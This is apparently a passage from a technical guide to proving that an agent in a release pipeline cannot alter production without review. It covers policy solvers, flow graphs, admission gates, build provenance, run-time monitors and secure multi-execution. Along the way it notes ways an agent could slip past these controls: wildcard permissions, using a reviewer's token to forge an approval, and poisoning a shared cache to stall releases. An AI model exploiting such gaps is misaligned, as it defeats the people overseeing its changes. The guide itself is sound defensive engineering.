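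### Turning an access policy into logic

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, AWS's tool for this analysis. An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies specific actions on specific resources by specific users or services, sometimes only under certain conditions, such as the request coming from a given range of network addresses. AWS grants a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova translates the policy into a logical formula that encodes these rules. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then searches for a request that the policy allows but the team's rule forbids.

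Suppose the production store has the following policy for write requests, where `*` stands for any sequence of characters.

| Statement | Effect | Who | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allow | `release-*` | `prod/*` |
| 2 | allow | `agent-*` | `*/preview/*` |
| 3 | deny | `agent-*` | `prod/live/*` |

The rule is that only `release-main` may write to anything under `prod/`. The solver therefore looks for an account name *p* and a location *r* that meet three conditions:

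- *r* begins with `prod/`, and *p* is not `release-main`.
- Statement 1 or statement 2 matches.
- Statement 3 does not match.

This example is small enough to solve by hand. If statement 1 matches, *p* begins with `release-`, so statement 3 cannot match. Any other account with that prefix, such as a `release-notes` account that publishes announcements, breaks the rule. If statement 2 matches, *p* begins with `agent-`, and *r* must contain `/preview/` without beginning with `prod/live/`. The account `agent-7` can therefore write to `prod/preview/app`.

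The team repairs the policy by changing `release-*` to `release-main` in statement 1 and `prod/live/*` to `prod/*` in statement 3. Statement 1 now matches only the permitted account, and statement 3 blocks every agent account throughout `prod/`. No counterexample remains for any name, including those of accounts not yet created. TLC and Alloy, by contrast, could check only up to a chosen number of identities.

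The repaired policy still has a gap, because AWS also checks the policy attached to the account that makes the request. An account called `helper` with its own permission to write to the store matches none of the three statements, so it can still write there. The team should make statement 3 deny everyone except `release-main`, since a denial overrides a permission in either policy.

Wildcards make the general problem very hard in theory, but Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. The tool returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it cannot translate. In 2018, AWS ran it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. *CloudSec* (2023), which presents a library for similar analyses, cites "A billion SMT queries a day", a later paper by Rungta, one of Zelkova's authors.

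Many of these checks don't require the customer to write a rule. AWS's storage console uses Zelkova to label each bucket as public or not public. *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020) describes IAM Access Analyzer, which uses Zelkova to summarise who has access to a resource. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) reports that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has received little dedicated research.

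### Permission and influence

A policy can restrict who writes to production without restricting what influences the writer. The rule about `prod/` would still hold if the release step read from a build cache that the agent can write to.

Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati (2026) address this problem for networks of devices on AWS in *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)*. They build a graph with an arrow from one device to another wherever the policies let the first send a message that the second receives. Information can flow from one device to another if a path connects them. A pipeline team could build a similar graph and check that every path from the agent to the store passes through the reviewer.

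Their analysis also finds flows that are easy to miss when reading a policy. In one example, each device may subscribe only to the message topic that carries its own name, and no device may use the name `private`. But the messaging system treats `#` as a wildcard, so a device that connects under the name `#` can subscribe to every topic, including `/private`.

The graph shows flows that the policies permit, whether or not they occur, so it can raise false alarms. It also omits influence that involves no message, such as an agent using up a shared quota. Ceragioli and colleagues assume that the cloud provider itself is trustworthy.

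Network settings need a separate check, because an access policy does not show which machines can connect to each other. *Reachability Analysis for AWS Based Networks* (Backes et al.) describes Tiros, which translates AWS network configurations into logic and checks them with solvers.

### Refusing a change before it takes effect

Like a drift scan, a policy check can run after a change. AWS Config, for example, runs Zelkova when somebody creates a resource or changes its policy, and then reports any violation. Admission control moves the check forward:

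1. The gate receives a requested change without applying it.
2. It computes the configuration that would result.
3. It checks that configuration against the rules.
4. It applies the change if every rule holds and refuses it otherwise.

If the configuration satisfies the rules at the start and every change passes through the gate, the rules always hold. The argument is the same as for a TLA+ invariant, but it applies to the real settings. The gate must fail closed, rejecting a change when the answer is "unknown".

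The gate also has to process changes one at a time, checking each against the result of the previous one. Suppose one administrator adds the agent to the group `builders` while another gives `builders` write access to production. Each change is harmless in the current configuration, but together they break the rule.

Rechecking everything takes time, so a gate may reuse earlier results. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records that tie each result to hashes of its inputs, the policy and the deployment context. The gate can then reject a result if any of these has changed. It would miss a change to an input left out of the record, and the paper cites earlier work that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects.

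Some changes are outside the gate's control. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) distinguishes actions that an enforcement mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. In March 2026, attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of a workflow step that runs the security scanner Trivy, according to GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026). A team that used the step could not have prevented the tag changes, but its gate could have refused any workflow that named the step by tag instead of by commit hash.

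### What signed build records establish

Admission control can also apply to software. The release step can require signed evidence of an image's origin before installing it. In-toto is a framework for signed statements about individual steps in a supply chain. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines a record of how a build happened and grades how trustworthy such records are. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the contents of an SLSA record.

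| Record | Contents | Who signs or vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| In-toto statement | A claim about one step, such as a test or a build | Whoever performed the step |
| SLSA build record | The artefact's hash, the builder, instructions, parameters and dependencies | The build service |
| Approval | The approver, the time and the decision | The review platform |

Projects often sign with Sigstore, which issues a short-lived key tied to the identity of a person or workflow and records the signature in a public log. The projects therefore do not need to protect a permanent key.

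For the example pipeline, a complete chain would link an approval to an installed image:

1. The approval names the commit with hash *h*.
2. The build record shows that builder *B* produced an image with hash *d* from commit *h*.
3. The release step verifies both records and installs only an image with hash *d*.

This is good evidence for the content rule if *B* is honest and its record lists every input. It does not establish that anyone read the change, and an agent that uses a reviewer's token can produce a valid approval. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating build records as proof of human authority. The chain also provides no evidence about noninterference. In the four-trace example, the approval and build records are the same whether A or B goes first.

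*Kettle* (2026) reduces the need to trust the builder. It runs the build in a protected area of the processor and places the build record's hash in a report that the hardware signs. A verifier can then check which environment produced the record, but still has to trust the hardware.

### Adoption and failures

Few teams get a complete chain without extra work. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 20 build and deployment platforms (*From Traceability to Justifiability*, 2026). Thirteen record approvals by default, but none does the same for build records, and only six offer them as an option. Azarang also examined 15 public repositories that had adopted such tools. Only seven had public releases with enough evidence to check, and five of those seven provided the link between artefact and build that their workflows declared.

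*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found signed build records for 51.4 percent of popular packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and for 25.9 percent of randomly chosen ones. The samples included only packages that release regularly.

Santos-Grueiro also tested an optional admission rule in the package manager pnpm. The rule refuses any version of a package that has weaker evidence than an earlier version. It blocked installation of 1.6 percent of the most popular packages and 7.6 percent of recently updated ones. One security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages.

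The rule was much less effective against attacks. It flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents involving stolen credentials, and the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence. Refusing every release less than a day old would have stopped 36 of the 41. In a wider census, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through the projects' own approved workflows, and the rule flagged none of them.

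Even a valid build record can point to the wrong source. npm lets maintainers name the GitHub repository that may publish their package. Until October 2026, it checked the repository's name but not its permanent ID, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, somebody else could claim the old name and publish a release with a valid build record. GitHub, which owns npm, now ties a publishing configuration to the repository's permanent ID at the first successful release. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

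A correct repository identity does not help if an attacker can change the repository's contents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports a malicious release from September 2026 with a valid build record that named the attacker's commit.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A monitor could watch every step of the pipeline and stop it just before a violation. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce. The argument has three steps:

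1. The monitor sees one run, so it must be able to judge that run without knowing what other runs would look like.
2. It cannot see the future, so it must stop a run as soon as the part so far breaks the policy, even if later steps might have put things right.
3. It has to act at some point, so every forbidden run must become recognisable after finitely many steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. The content rule and access control are both examples. A guarantee that every approved change eventually goes live is not a safety property, because a change that hasn't gone live yet could still do so later. It becomes one if each change must go live within an hour of approval.

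Noninterference is defined by comparing runs, so a monitor that observes only one run at a time cannot enforce it exactly. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter safety property that implies noninterference, but it will also stop some harmless runs.

### Label tracking

Label tracking is the usual way to enforce a stricter rule. The monitor marks unreviewed content as untrusted and passes the mark on to everything computed from that content. It then blocks untrusted data from reaching production unless the review gate has endorsed them.

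Copying marks from inputs to results is not enough, as a short release script shows:

```
first := A
if u = 1 then first := B
```

If *u* is 0, the second assignment never runs. A monitor that tracks only the assignments executed in this run leaves `first` marked as trusted, although its value depends on *u*.

A coarser rule avoids this mistake. Schneider's example is a monitor that stops a program from sending messages once it has read a file. For the pipeline, the monitor would stop a job from doing anything visible to production once the job has read unreviewed content. The script above reads *u* in every run, so the monitor always stops it before the rollout. But the monitor would also stop a release job that reads the review queue only to write "three proposals waiting" in its log.

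The monitor's marks must not depend on what the agent does. If the monitor marks a cache entry as untrusted only after the agent has written to it, the agent can block a release by writing to an entry that the release job needs. To prevent this, the team has to treat the whole cache as untrusted from the start, even if the agent never uses it. The monitor also has to recognise every source of unreviewed content, including queue lengths and error codes.

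*Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that no tool can detect violations of noninterference exactly, whether it analyses a program in advance or watches it run. According to the paper, all the methods known at the time that avoid false alarms use a technique called multi-execution, which changes what insecure programs do instead of detecting violations.

### Secure multi-execution

Devriese and Piessens's *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* describes running a program once for each security level. Each run receives the inputs its level may depend on and default values for the rest, and only its outputs at that level take effect.

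The release step would need two runs. The production run receives a default value, say 0, instead of *u*, and only its rollout commands take effect. The full run receives the real *u*, and only its messages to developers and agents take effect. The engineer's release step now always starts with A, so *u* no longer affects production, even if nobody has found the flaw. A program that already satisfies noninterference behaves as before in every run that finishes.

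In tests with JavaScript programs and two security levels, running the copies sequentially at least doubled the running time of most programs. Running them in parallel on two processor cores added 2 to 25 percent, but used 50 to 100 percent more memory. This overhead would probably be acceptable for a release script.

Actions that cannot be undone are a greater obstacle. Deploying a service twice could cause damage, and the script may need the result of the first deployment to continue. Devriese and Piessens perform each such action once, in the run at the action's own level, and pass the result to the other run. But the full run waits forever if it requests a rollback that the production run never requests.

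The default values can also destroy data, whereas a bad default in a web browser might cause a useless request. Suppose a cleanup job deletes every production database that no open proposal mentions. The production run receives an empty list of proposals, so it deletes all the databases, even though secure multi-execution has correctly removed the influence of unreviewed content.

A team could separate planning from action, run only the planning code twice, and compare the two plans. Devriese and Piessens describe an earlier system, TightLip, that similarly compares a process with a copy that receives no confidential data. If the plans differ, the team could hold the release for human review, which prevents damage but lets unreviewed content delay production. It could instead always carry out the production run's plan, which preserves noninterference but may delete the databases.

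The review gate needs an exception, since approved content must enter the production run. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the technique to permit deliberate releases of secret information, and a pipeline would need the equivalent for integrity. The team must also control the code and its inputs, which it cannot do inside a hosted service.

### Assumptions and live checks

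The table lists the main assumptions behind a proof for the example pipeline. "Full" means the check covers the assumption if the provider enforces its own rules and no change bypasses the check.

| Assumption | Live check | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the release step may write to production | Policy analysis before every change | Full |
| No chain of permissions bypasses the reviewer | Flow graph built from all the policies | Full for flows that need a permission |
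| No unexpected network path reaches the store | Network analysis with a tool such as Tiros | Full for the network settings analysed |
| Only approved content goes live | Comparison of hashes at installation | Full |
| Merging adds only reviewed changes | Independent merge and comparison | Full |
| The image comes from the approved source | Signed build record | Partial, because the builder may be dishonest |
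| Outside workflow steps stay the same | Refusal of steps named by tag | Partial, because a step may download other code |
| Approving accounts belong to different people | Comparison with the staff list | Partial, because a stolen token also passes |
| The team's own release script ignores unreviewed content | Label tracking or secure multi-execution | Full for the inputs it covers, but may block or change releases |
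| Hosted services ignore unreviewed content when they choose an order or a time | **None** | Paired test runs can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out |
| Jobs do not influence each other through delays or shared processor caches | **None** | Separate machines reduce the risk |
| The provider enforces access policies as documented | **None** | Trial requests test only individual cases |
| The reviewer read and understood the change | **None** | An approval records only the decision |
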